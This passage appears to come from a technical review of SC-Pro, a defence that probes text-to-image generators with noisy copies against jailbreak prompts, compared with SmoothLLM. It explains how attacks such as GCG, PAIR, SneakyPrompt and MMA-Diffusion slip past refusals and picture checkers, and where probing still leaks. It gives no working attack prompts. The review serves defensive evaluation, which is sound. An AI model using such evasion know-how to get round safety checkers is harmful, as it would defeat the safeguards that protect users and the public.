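Both studies confirm that random character changes stop most GCG attacks, but they also show that the changes give much weaker protection against PAIR and greatly reduce quality on harmless prompts. The weaker protection against PAIR fits the fragility argument, because PAIR's requests are readable and don't depend on an exact string of characters.

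In the RESTA study, Hase and colleagues compared noise in every direction with noise that only lengthens or shortens each embedding. Against PAIR, the noise that changed only length gave the better balance between blocking attacks and keeping answers useful. SC-Pro's noise has no preferred direction, and Park and colleagues did not test directional noise, so it remains open whether such noise would work better there.

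Researchers now treat SmoothLLM mainly as a baseline to beat or something to criticise. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a newer smoothing method and reports that it balances harmlessness and helpfulness significantly better. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tests SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth and other defences on six open-weight models to trace each failure to the assumption behind the defence.

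A random change can even help an attacker. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded more often when the prompts were paraphrased than with no defence. The study collected only one answer per prompt, so chance may account for part of the rise. But Ji and colleagues had already found a possible mechanism. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the paraphrases contained a readable jailbreak strategy, such as role play or a request for a particular output format. In a separate test, people saw two paraphrased prompts and one answer, and matched the answer to the right prompt 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. At least some of the apparent gibberish in GCG prompts has a meaning for the model, and paraphrasing can preserve it.

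### Why a vote over pictures is different

SmoothLLM and SC-Pro both make noisy copies of a prompt and count verdicts, but an attack fails differently in each. SmoothLLM protects a language model that has been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the adversarial suffix suppresses that refusal. Damaging the suffix restores the refusal, so the model gives mostly harmless answers to the altered copies, and SmoothLLM can return one of them. Stable Diffusion isn't trained to refuse, so it may still produce forbidden pictures from the altered copies, and SC-Pro detects the attack only when the checker recognises one.

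For SC-Pro, the noise must undo the evasion without removing the harmful content. If a probe turns a forbidden scene into an innocent one, the checker labels it safe, which counts in favour of the request. If enough probes do this, the user receives the picture from the unchanged input, which is still harmful. Stronger noise is therefore not necessarily safer for SC-Pro, even apart from its effect on harmless users. The same kind of damage helps SmoothLLM, because the answer it returns comes from a damaged copy.

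SmoothLLM has a related problem with too much noise. When Robey and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the characters, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense. Their judge counted these replies as successful jailbreaks because they contained no stock refusal phrases. Incoherent text doesn't mislead a picture checker in this way, but the checker can pass a picture simply because it is too poor to recognise.

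The voting rules differ for the same reason. SmoothLLM is meant to return a harmless answer, so a majority is enough. SC-Pro looks for evidence against the original picture, and at its strictest setting it blocks the request if the checker flags even one of 16 probes. A majority rule would let an attack through even if the checker flagged a third of them. But under the strict rule, a single mistaken flag blocks a harmless request, whereas a majority vote would mostly outweigh the checker's occasional mistakes.

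Robey and colleagues tried a variant that, like SC-Pro, answers the unchanged prompt when the vote comes out safe. They reported similar protection and no loss of quality on one benchmark. As they describe it, though, the vote comes out safe unless every altered copy produces a jailbroken answer. This is puzzling because a brittle attack would fail on some of the copies, and the model would then answer the original attack prompt.

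### Is it just a stricter check?

SC-Pro's results could have a simpler explanation. The method blocks a request if any of 16 pictures is flagged, and this stricter check would catch more attacks even if adversarial prompts were not especially fragile. With the built-in checker on Stable Diffusion, the share of harmless prompts that passed also fell, from 98.67 to 88.67 per cent, when Park and colleagues added spherical probing of the prompt embedding. If the checker's errors were independent, requiring all 16 pictures to pass would by itself reduce that share to about 81 per cent.

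The I2P prompts are a useful test of whether SC-Pro relies on the fragility of optimised wording, because people wrote them and no search placed them in a narrow region. If it does, it should help much less against I2P than against SneakyPrompt. With the built-in checker, however, both bypass rates fell by roughly three quarters, from 48.67 to 12.33 per cent for I2P and from 67.33 to 18.67 per cent for SneakyPrompt. With MHSC, the proportional drop was larger for I2P. SneakyPrompt showed the larger drop only with Q16, whose training data do not support the detection of sexual content.

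This result is consistent with the weaker form of the fragility argument, since a suggestive prompt may produce pictures near the checker's boundary without any optimisation. Alternatively, some I2P prompts may produce explicit pictures only some of the time, in which case sixteen pictures give the checker more chances to detect one. Blocking such a prompt may well be right, but the block would result from repeated sampling.

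Comparing latent probing with prompt probing also helps test whether the optimised wording is the fragile part. Latent probing leaves the attacker's words and their embedding untouched, so prompt probing should do clearly better if the wording is fragile. Park and colleagues conclude that it does better and use it by default, but their full results are more mixed. The table shows the change in bypass rate on Stable Diffusion, in percentage points, when prompt probing replaces latent probing. In the attack columns, a minus sign means that prompt probing let fewer attacks through.

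| Checker and probe pattern | Harmless prompts | SneakyPrompt | I2P | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in, spherical | −3.8 | −11.8 | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| Built-in, circular | 0 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +1.3 |
| MHSC, spherical | −0.7 | +0.3 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| MHSC, circular | +0.3 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Q16, spherical | +0.5 | −4.0 | +1.2 | +4.0 |
| Q16, circular | −0.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 | +2.5 |

Prompt probing let fewer attacks through than latent probing in only 6 of the 18 comparisons. It did better against all three attacks only with the built-in checker and spherical probes, where it also blocked more harmless prompts, so some of its advantage there may come from a stricter setting. The second row is the fairest comparison because both methods let through 91.00 per cent of harmless prompts. Latent probing was better against every attack in that row.

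These results count against the idea that adversarial wording is uniquely fragile, but they do not rule out fragility in general. A spherical probe moves the latent far less than a fresh random draw would, yet this was often enough to produce a picture that the checker flagged. The particular picture that passed the checker may be what is fragile, whichever input the program changes.

Park and colleagues also tested checks on noisy copies of a finished picture. SneakyPrompt's bypass rate was 37.00 per cent with this method and 18.67 per cent with SC-Pro, so repeated checks of essentially the same picture caught fewer attacks than checks of newly generated ones. The text does not give the share of harmless prompts that passed with the noisy copies, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The test also does not show that the new pictures have to come from nearby inputs, because sixteen pictures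 from the same prompt with unrelated latents might expose as many attacks.

Separating the explanations would require comparing three systems set to let the same share of harmless prompts pass. The first would be SC-Pro, the second would generate 16 pictures from the unchanged prompt with fresh latents, and the third would generate one picture and use a stricter checker, such as the built-in one with lower thresholds. If all three stopped equally many attacks, SC-Pro's benefit would come from strictness alone, and the 15 extra pictures would be unnecessary. If SC-Pro and the fresh latents both beat the single check, the benefit would come from checking a variety of pictures. Only a lead for SC-Pro over the fresh latents would show that nearby inputs matter. If the stronger fragility argument is right, that lead should be larger on SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion than on I2P. Park and colleagues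 ran neither of the two control systems.

Their explanation for the difference between spherical and circular probing is also doubtful. They suggest that spherical probing does better on text-to-image models because the prompt embedding has few enough dimensions to explore, and that circular probing does better in image editing because the picture embedding has too many. But in Stable Diffusion the prompt embedding is larger than the picture embedding, with 59,136 numbers against 16,384. Fifteen points are too few to cover either space, so they can only be used as a sample to estimate what share of the surrounding inputs the checker would flag.

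### What a certificate requires

Randomised smoothing, the technique that inspired SmoothLLM, turns such a sample into a mathematical guarantee. It starts from an ordinary classifier f, for instance one that labels photographs, and defines a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g considers many noisy versions of it and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(x + noise) = c] is largest

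The noise usually comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small change to x shifts the cloud of noisy versions only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was. If one label has a clear enough majority, no small change can overturn it. For two labels, a theorem that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019 guarantees that g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than

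R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower bound, above one half, on the probability of the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This guarantee is called a certificate.

A certificate requires the system to act on the smoothed majority verdict and to draw its noise from a known distribution. The attacker's change must be limited in size, measured in the same space as the noise. The system must also take enough independent samples to put a reliable lower bound on p. Robey and colleagues note that smoothing defences for image classifiers need hundreds or thousands of queries per input.

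SC-Pro takes far fewer samples. In the revised version, only 15 of the 16 spherical probes are random. Suppose the checker labels all 15 safe, and let u be the true share of inputs at that distance whose pictures it would flag. The probability of 15 safe results is (1 − u)¹⁵. To find the largest u that the results leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence, we set this equal to 0.05:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

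Even if all 15 probes are safe, the unsafe share could therefore be as high as about 18 per cent. If the checker flags one of the 15, the limit rises to about 28 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 299 random probes, all safe, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take 2,995. The calculation does not apply to circular probing, because the probes in a batch all lie in one plane and are not independent.

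Even under generous assumptions, SC-Pro would have only a very weak certificate. If we treat its probes as normal noise with σ = 0.15 and take 0.82 as the lower bound on p, the certified radius R is about 0.14, while the probes lie 36.5 units from the original prompt embedding. Ten thousand safe probes would raise R only to about 0.5. The certificate would also apply to a majority vote, which is not the rule SC-Pro uses.

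A larger sample would not solve the more basic problem that smoothing was designed for an attacker who slightly changes a given photograph. Someone writing a prompt can choose any words, so there is no original prompt from which to measure a limited change. The certificate would also guarantee only that the verdict stays the same under small changes, not that it is correct. If the checker cannot recognise violence, smoothing would certify the wrong verdict on a violent prompt.

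SC-Pro has no certificate, and Park and colleagues don't claim one. Their evidence is the bypass rates they measured on particular collections of attacks. The closest substitute would be a conditional guarantee like Kumarappan and Mehrotra's. An operator could measure how often the checker flags probes from known attacks and use that rate to calculate how likely similar attacks are to pass.

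## How many attacks does probing stop, and how many harmless prompts does it block?

In the main test by Park and colleagues, SC-Pro cut the share of attacks that succeeded by 72 to 91 per cent, depending on the attack. It also raised the share of harmless requests that were blocked from about 1 in 75 to about 1 in 9. Both effects were quite different with other generators and checkers.

### The main experiment

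Park and colleagues tested SC-Pro on four sets of 200 prompts. The harmless set came from LAION-COCO, a public collection of captioned pictures. The SneakyPrompt team supplied a set of finished attack prompts, and the other two sets came from I2P and MMA-Diffusion. SC-Pro probed each prompt's embedding 16 times. The researchers ran the test three times with different random numbers and averaged the results.

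The table gives the bypass rates from the May version for Stable Diffusion v1.5 with its built-in checker and spherical probing.

| Prompt set | Checker alone | Checker with SC-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98.67% | 88.67% |
| SneakyPrompt | 67.33% | 18.67% |
| I2P | 48.67% | 12.33% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 30.33% | 2.83% |

MMA-Diffusion has the lowest bypass rate in both columns, probably because of what it optimises. *AEIOU* (2024), which presents another defence for image generators, explains that MMA-Diffusion works on the text encoder, looking for a prompt whose embedding stays close to that of an explicit request while the wording avoids obvious cues. Such a prompt can get past a word filter, but it is likely to produce an openly explicit picture, which a picture checker often catches. *AEIOU* also warns that a defence which resists one kind of attack may not resist another, so the 2.83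 per cent is weak evidence about other attacks.

With 200 prompts per set, these figures have a sampling error of several percentage points. The true rate of false refusals on captions like these could plausibly be between 7 and 16 per cent.

For a public service, the false refusal rate matters more than it appears to in the table, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 100 is an attack as strong as SneakyPrompt. Out of 10,000 requests, the checker alone would stop 33 of the 100 attacks and refuse 132 harmless requests. SC-Pro would stop 81 attacks and refuse 1,122 harmless requests, which is about 20 more false refusals for each additional attack stopped. If a tenth of all requests were attacks, it would be about two more.

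The 16 verdicts are not independent of one another. The checker alone passes a harmless prompt 98.67 per cent of the time, so nine independent checks would pass 88.67 per cent, which is about the share that SC-Pro passed. SC-Pro had about the same effect as four independent checks on SneakyPrompt, and as three on I2P and MMA-Diffusion. The checker seems to flag the same attack prompts repeatedly, while its mistakes on harmless prompts are more scattered. Many of the attacks that still pass are probably ones whose pictures the checker rarely flags.

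### Other generators and checkers

Park and colleagues repeated the test on SDXL and on the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers Stable Diffusion away from unsafe content. The next table shows bypass rates without and with spherical probing. Its figures come from the January version, which used the threshold of 15/16 everywhere, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above.

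| Generator and checker | Harmless | SneakyPrompt | I2P | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, built-in | 97.3 → 87.3% | 67.3 → 18.3% | 48.7 → 11.3% | 30.3 → 2.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, MHSC | 98.8 → 97.5% | 63.0 → 36.8% | 50.8 → 24.2% | 19.5 → 6.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, Q16 | 91.5 → 66.7% | 72.7 → 17.2% | 83.8 → 42.8% | 82.2 → 23.0% |
| SDXL, built-in | 98.5 → 96.0% | 69.0 → 45.5% | 77.5 → 57.0% | 58.0 → 32.5% |
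| SDXL, MHSC | 97.5 → 97.5% | 66.0 → 51.0% | 71.0 → 53.0% | 61.0 → 41.5% |
| SDXL, Q16 | 93.0 → 85.0% | 92.0 → 74.0% | 92.0 → 85.0% | 94.5 → 86.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, built-in | 97.5 → 96.5% | 83.5 → 62.5% | 93.5 → 77.5% | 44.5 → 15.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, MHSC | 98.0 → 97.5% | 81.0 → 70.0% | 30.5 → 16.0% | 73.7 → 44.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Q16 | 99.0 → 83.0% | 95.5 → 58.0% | 96.7 → 78.7% | 91.0 → 55.0% |

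On Stable Diffusion, SC-Pro refuses far fewer harmless prompts with MHSC than with the built-in checker, only 1 in 40, but it also stops fewer SneakyPrompt attacks. In the public service example, each extra attack stopped would add about 5 false refusals instead of 20. MHSC was trained on AI-generated pictures, which may make it more reliable on them. An operator could accept some more false refusals and run additional probes.

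The SDXL results are much weaker. With the built-in checker, SC-Pro still let through 45.5 per cent of SneakyPrompt attacks and 57 per cent of I2P prompts. With Q16, it let through at least 74 per cent of every attack set. Park and colleagues attribute the higher rates on SDXL to their reuse of prompts designed to attack Stable Diffusion with its built-in checker, which less often do what the attacker wants in other setups.

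The way SDXL was probed probably contributed too. The noise scale had been chosen on Stable Diffusion, and probing changed only the prompt embedding that enters SDXL's base model. The summary vector stayed the same, and so did a second copy of the prompt for the refiner, a network that improves the finished picture. These unchanged inputs may have kept the probe pictures close to the original. The results on harmless prompts support this explanation, because their bypass rate with the built-in checker fell by only 2.5 points on SDXL, compared with 10 on Stable Diffusion. SC-Pro's probing was therefore gentler on SDXL, and stronger noise might have caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts.

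The SDXL figures may also be less precise, because they may come from one run rather than an average of three. All of them are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be after one run over 200 prompts. Averaging three runs would usually produce some values between those multiples, as it does for Stable Diffusion.

### The threshold and the noise scale

Park and colleagues ran Q16 on Stable Diffusion at the strict setting in January and at a looser one in May, so comparing the two versions of the paper provides a test of the threshold.

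| Setting with Q16 | Harmless prompts that pass | SneakyPrompt attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 alone (January) | 91.50% | 72.67% |
| SC-Pro, looser threshold (May) | 86.00% | 53.17% |
| SC-Pro, threshold of 15/16 (January) | 66.67% | 17.17% |

Moving from Q16 alone to the looser version of SC-Pro stops about 3.5 more attacks in every hundred for each additional harmless prompt in a hundred that it refuses. Moving on to the strict version stops only about 1.9 more for each additional refusal. The strict setting looks impressive if one sees only the attacks, but it refuses one harmless prompt in three. At a rate of false refusals that is still high for a public service, more than half of the attacks get through. (The comparison is approximate, since other details may have changed between the versions.)

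*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes comparing defences by their rate of false refusals when they catch 95 per cent of attacks. The survey calls this measure particularly important for commercial services, where frequent false alarms are unacceptable. With 16 probes and a noise scale of 0.15, SC-Pro's spherical probing reaches 95 per cent in only one of the 27 attack results in the January table, for MMA-Diffusion on Stable Diffusion with the built-in checker. In the other 26 cases, the only stricter threshold would block every request. An operator who needed to catch 95 per cent of attacks would have to change the noise, the number of probes or the checker.

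The noise scale involves a similar trade-off. With very little noise, the probe pictures are almost copies of the original, and the checker repeats its mistake. More noise makes the pictures vary more, which gives the checker more chances to flag an attack but also to wrongly flag a harmless picture.

The straight-line model from the fragility argument shows why harmless prompts can suddenly start to fail. Suppose that at the chosen noise scale of 0.15 a harmless prompt has a margin of 3 and an attack has a margin of 1, in units of the typical change that the noise causes. If a single flag blocks the request, the harmless prompt passes 98 per cent of the time and the attack 7 per cent. Doubling the noise halves both margins, which lowers the attack's pass rate slightly, to 0.4 per cent, but cuts the harmless prompt's to 35 per cent. Reducing the noise to 0.05 triples both margins, and the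 attack then passes 98 per cent of the time. A useful noise scale has to lie between these extremes, and its position depends on the generator and the checker.

Park and colleagues appear to have chosen the noise scale and the threshold on the same prompts they used to report results. They mark the selected settings on plots of bypass rates for the test sets and mention no separate set for tuning. This usually makes results look somewhat too good. The effect is probably small here, because they chose among only five noise scales and 15 thresholds, and the largest drops in bypass rate are far bigger than any error this choice could plausibly cause. The May version's requirement that 85 per cent of harmless prompts pass is a more serious concern, because it applies only to these 200 captions. A service whose users send different requests would have to measure its own rate of false refusals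 and might need another threshold.

### Image editing

In a smaller experiment on editing, Park and colleagues took 61 attacked pictures from MMA-Diffusion, in which an attacker has slightly altered the supplied picture so that the edited result gets past the built-in checker. They compared these with 61 harmless edits, selected because their prompts contain words such as "man", "face" or "hair". Like the attacks, these edits involve people, so they make a better comparison than arbitrary captions would.

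The table gives the January bypass rates for probes of the picture embedding, with a threshold of 14/16.

| Checker | Prompt set | Checker alone | Spherical | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Harmless | 97.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Built-in | Attacks | 79.2% | 24.6% | 8.2% |
| MHSC | Harmless | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| MHSC | Attacks | 26.2% | 14.8% | 13.1% |
| Q16 | Harmless | 99.5% | 95.1% | 77.0% |
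| Q16 | Attacks | 68.9% | 47.5% | 44.3% |

With the built-in checker, spherical probing let through 68.9 per cent of the attacks when it changed the latent, 60.7 per cent when it changed the prompt embedding and 24.6 per cent when it changed the picture embedding. Picture probing also blocked slightly fewer harmless edits than prompt probing, so strictness does not explain its advantage. A better explanation is that the attacker optimised the picture against this checker, so changing the picture disrupts the part of the attack that gets past it. This supports the fragility argument more strongly than any of the text-to-image results, where changing the latent often worked as well as changing the prompt embedding.

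MHSC is a useful comparison because the attacker did not optimise against it. With MHSC, the three inputs gave similar bypass rates, between 11.5 and 16.4 per cent. Without probing, MHSC let through 26.2 per cent of the attacks, almost the same as the built-in checker with spherical probing, and it allowed more harmless edits. Replacing the checker therefore stopped about as many attacks as generating 16 pictures. This advantage might not last, since an attacker who knew about the change could optimise against MHSC instead.

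These comparisons rest on few pictures. The 8.2 per cent for circular probing is 5 pictures out of 61, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 4 and 18 per cent. The gap between 5 and 15 pictures with the built-in checker is probably real, but chance could easily produce the gaps of one and two pictures for MHSC and Q16. Every probing result is a whole number of pictures out of 61, so Park and colleagues may have run the editing probes only once.

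### Spherical or circular?

In the January table, spherical probing let fewer attacks through than circular probing in 16 of the 27 comparisons and more in the other 11, although according to the accompanying text it did better in every text-to-image test. Many of the differences are only one or two percentage points. Spherical probing had its clearest advantage on Stable Diffusion with the built-in checker, where it stopped more attacks of all three types and passed more harmless prompts (87.3 per cent against 82.3).

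The January version again describes spherical probing as better for editing, but circular probing let fewer attacks through in six of the nine combinations of three checkers and three possible inputs. Spherical probing let fewer through in one, and two were ties. The May version instead says that circular probing is better for editing.

Park and colleagues also changed their explanation. In January, they argued that the inputs' many dimensions put circular probing at a disadvantage, an argument that would not predict any advantage for it in editing. In May, they attributed its success in editing to the large number of dimensions, although the picture embedding is smaller than the prompt embedding.

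Circular probing makes larger changes than random probing at the same noise scale, which may explain part of the pattern. Larger changes should catch more attacks and block more harmless requests. Circular probing did both in editing with the built-in checker and with Q16, and on Stable Diffusion with Q16 for SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion. But this doesn't explain why it caught fewer attacks and blocked more harmless requests with the built-in checker on text prompts. A fair comparison would adjust each method's noise scale until both passed the same share of harmless requests.

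### What the bypass rate leaves out

The bypass rate includes harmless pictures that pass the checker, so it is most misleading when an attack often fails to produce what the attacker wanted. Before any probing, 93.5 per cent of I2P prompts got past the built-in checker with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 48.7 per cent with ordinary Stable Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion is designed to avoid unsafe content, so its rate was probably higher because many of its pictures were mild enough for the checker to pass them correctly.

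A prompt can get past a checker without producing a harmful picture. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of false refusals, tested five image-generation systems on harmless prompts that look harmful and on prompts that really are harmful. It recorded refusals, and three vision-language models then voted on whether each delivered picture was harmful. One system was Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a checker that compares pictures with fixed concepts, like the built-in checker in Park and colleagues' tests. This system let through 83.5 per cent of the harmful sexual prompts, but only 60.3 per cent of the full set produced a picture that the vote judged harmful. More than a quarter of the apparent bypasses therefore delivered nothing that the vote judged harmful.

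Applied to SC-Pro, such a count would lower the bypass rates both with and without probing. It might make the defence look better, because a prompt that produces 16 unflagged pictures is more likely to be producing harmless ones than a prompt that produces a single unflagged picture, at least for content the checker can recognise. But SC-Pro prevented no harm when it blocked attacks that would have delivered a harmless picture. The published bypass rates don't show which effect is larger.

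*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), another benchmark, generates two pictures per prompt and counts the prompts for which at least one picture is risky. A multimodal language model judges the pictures, using a description of the risky elements to look for in each case, because existing detectors, including Q16, do not reliably recognise all 14 of the benchmark's categories. This method would separate the judging of results from the defence, whereas Park and colleagues use the same checker for both.

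Counting a prompt as successful if any attempt works also reflects how people use an online service, since someone whose request fails can send it again and get a new latent. The average over three runs gives the chance that one attempt passes, but not how many of the 200 prompts passed at least once. If each of SneakyPrompt's prompts had an 18.67 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, about 64 per cent of them would pass within five attempts. Resending failed prompts would not help an attacker if the same fifth passed every time and the rest always failed.

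### Which harmless prompts?

The rate of false refusals depends on which harmless prompts are tested. Park and colleagues say they chose harmless captions with an NSFW ("not safe for work") score above 0.99 out of 1. This is probably a mistake, because such a score would mean the captions were almost certainly sexual, yet 98.67 per cent of the resulting pictures passed a nudity checker. The captions are probably ordinary, so the set is unlikely to contain many borderline requests, such as for an anatomical drawing or a classical nude.

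Those are the requests on which a safety checker is most likely to err. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large set of training pictures, reports that some of the pictures its nudity detectors flagged were mild or even safe, typically showing sculptures and paintings. Its scores shift gradually from safe to explicit pictures, with no clear gap at which to set a threshold. The rules in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image checkers, flag exposed genitals but exempt medical illustrations, and they make a similar exception for nudity in certain cultures and sports such as sumo. A checker that measures only how close a picture is to the idea of nudity cannot apply these exemptions, and probing repeats the same judgement 16 times.

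OVERT is a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound risky. Cheng and colleagues had a language model write the prompts, removed those that were actually harmful, and kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. The final benchmark has 4,600 prompts in nine categories. The tests used 200 from each category, or 100 for the web version of DALL-E 3.

| System | Harmless prompts refused, all categories | Harmless prompts refused, sexual content |
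|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a picture checker | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 34.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% |
| DALL-E 3, web version | 51.7% | 36.5% |

These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, because Cheng and colleagues looked for prompts that systems tend to refuse. The systems are no longer the newest, but the comparison shows that false refusals were common in commercial products too. Across systems and categories, higher rates of safe responses to harmful prompts went with more refusals of harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898). Setting SC-Pro's threshold involves the same trade-off within a single system.

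The Stable Diffusion row allows a rough estimate of how many harmless prompts SC-Pro would refuse. If the checker flags 7.5 per cent of pictures from harmless prompts that sound sexual, and its flags are independent, requiring all 16 probes to pass would refuse about 71 per cent of those prompts. If the flags always fall on the same prompts, it would refuse 7.5 per cent. If the 16 probes are equivalent to nine independent checks, as for Park and colleagues' harmless captions, it would refuse about half. Some of those refusals might be justified, since 6 per cent of these supposedly harmless prompts produced a picture that the vote judged harmful.

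The estimate is crude because it combines results from two different versions of Stable Diffusion. Running SC-Pro on OVERT's harmless and harmful prompts would give a measurement instead. It would also cover categories such as violence and self-harm, which the captions and the sexual I2P prompts do not. There seems to be no published test of this kind and no independent replication of Park and colleagues' results.

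## Does probing work on any image model, and what does it cost to run?

Probing can run on any generator whose latent or embeddings the operator can change. Park and colleagues tested it on only three generators, all from the Stable Diffusion family, so their results don't show that it stops attacks on others. Probing takes about sixteen times as much computing as an ordinary request. A variant called SC-Pro-o needs less computing because it makes the probe pictures with a faster model, but in some tests it let through more attacks than the safety checker alone.

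### Who can run it

The January version of the paper called the method "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with different diffusion models and safety checkers. SC-Pro can at least be run on different models, because it treats the generator as a function from inputs to pictures and doesn't depend on the network's internal structure.

A company that hosts its own generator, or anyone who runs an open model, can add probing. A business that buys pictures from a closed service usually can't, because the embedding and the latent stay on the provider's servers. Control over the seed, the number that determines the random latent, would not help, because a new seed gives an unrelated latent and probing requires one close to the original.

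Such a customer could still send the same prompt 16 times and run a checker on the results, but would pay for 16 pictures. Park and colleagues did not test this method, which uses fresh latents, so nobody knows how well it works.

### Three related generators

The experiments covered Stable Diffusion v1.5, SDXL and Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting. Safe Latent Diffusion is Stable Diffusion with steering added, so the tests involved only two network designs. Both use CLIP text encoders and a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy array in stages and then enlarges it again. Even with these similar designs, probing worked much worse on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion.

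Generators have since adopted different networks and text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models (*Flux-Guard*, 2026). The number of text encoders grew from one CLIP model in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and two in SDXL to three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1 (*Tuning Just Enough*, 2026). The newer systems include encoders based on language models such as T5 and Llama.

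No published test of SC-Pro seems to cover these newer models or the generators built into chat models. Latent probing should be the easier part to transfer to FLUX and similar models, because they also start from an array of normally distributed random numbers. The distances calculated for Stable Diffusion's latent therefore carry over once the operator adjusts for the new array's size. But a model that builds a picture token by token has no such starting array, so the operator could only probe embeddings.

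Prompt probing needs more adjustment. The noise scale of 0.15 suited the values in CLIP's embeddings, but another encoder may produce much larger or smaller values. If they were typically ten times larger, the same noise would be a tenth as strong relative to them, and the probe pictures might barely differ. The operator would have to choose the scale again, using harmless prompts and known attacks.

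The layout of the embedding also matters. In Stable Diffusion, every prompt fills 77 rows. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers five recent open models whose encoders produce a varying number of rows. Some rows hold the user's words and others hold fixed system instructions and formatting markers, so an operator would have to decide whether to add noise to the fixed rows as well. If a model has several encoders, the operator would also have to choose which outputs to change. The weak results on SDXL suggest that leaving some of them unchanged makes probing less effective.

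Other defences have lost accuracy on newer models. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors at thresholds that flagged 5 per cent of harmless prompts. One of them, IGD, which classifies the noise that the generator predicts, caught 90.8 per cent of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 75.9 per cent on the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Some of the detectors needed adapting to the new architectures, which may account for part of the loss. SC-Pro might transfer better because it doesn't read the generator's internal signals, but this would need to be tested.

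### Old attacks on new models

Such a test would need attacks that still work. Wang and colleagues ran several collections of prompts on their five models without any safeguard and had a vision-language model judge whether each picture was risky. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of pornographic pictures across the five models.

| Prompt collection | How the prompts arose | Pornographic pictures |
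|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | Optimised against older models | 1–26% |
| I2P | Written by people | 3–16% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Optimised against older Stable Diffusion models | 45–60% |
| RevGen | Descriptions of real pictures | 31–77% |

If someone repeated Park and colleagues' experiment on these models with MMA-Diffusion or I2P, most of the pictures would be harmless. The bypass rate would be high, and nobody could tell from it whether probing had failed.

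Wang and colleagues built the RevGen collection by having a vision-language model write prompts intended to reproduce real pictures, without searching for wording that evades a safeguard. These prompts produced the largest number of pornographic pictures on four of the five models. They don't rely on odd wording that random noise could disrupt, so probing would depend on the checker recognising the content. The experiment did not use a checker, so it is unknown how many of the pictures would get past one.

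### The cost of sixteen pictures

A request that passes needs 16 pictures in all if the unchanged input counts as one of the probes, and 17 if it does not.

The waiting time depends on the generator. The first four rows of the table use timings by Li and colleagues for 50-step generation on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The other rows use timings by Wang and colleagues on an H20, a data-centre processor. The last column multiplies the time for one picture by 16.

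| Generator | One picture | Sixteen pictures, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 2.4 s | 38 s |
| SDXL | 6.6 s | 1 min 46 s |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.2 s | 5 min 40 s |
| Z-Image | 62.4 s | 16 min 38 s |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 5.0 s | 1 min 19 s |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 14.1 s | 3 min 46 s |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 25.2 s | 6 min 43 s |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 28.1 s | 7 min 30 s |

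An operator could generate the pictures in parallel on several processors. The user would then wait not much longer than usual, but the service would still do sixteen times the work.

The operator could also generate the probes in turn and stop when the outcome is certain. At a threshold of 15/16, a single flag settles it. If the checker flags each probe independently with probability q, the expected number of pictures is

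[1 − (1 − q)¹⁶] / q

This comes to 2 pictures when q is 50 per cent, about 8 when it is 10 per cent and nearly 15 when it is 1 per cent. Stopping early therefore saves the most pictures on obvious attacks. A harmless request that passes still needs all 16 pictures, and harmless requests make up most of a service's traffic.

Newer detectors avoid repeated generation. At each step, many generators run the network once with the prompt and once without it, and use the difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. Li and colleagues' detector compares the network's internal activity in these two runs at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, then makes one decision. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, a blocked request took 0.7 seconds instead of 2.4, and an accepted one continued to the end. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector caught an average of 94.8 per cent of unsafe prompts on that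 model.

These results aren't directly comparable with SC-Pro's, because Li and colleagues counted unsafe prompts whether or not the resulting picture would have got past a checker. Their detector also needs training for each generator and each type of content, on 144 examples of that content and 256 harmless ones. SC-Pro can use an existing checker as it is, which is an advantage for an operator without such examples. But SC-Pro must repeat its probing for every request, whereas the detector's training happens only once.

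### Probing a faster model

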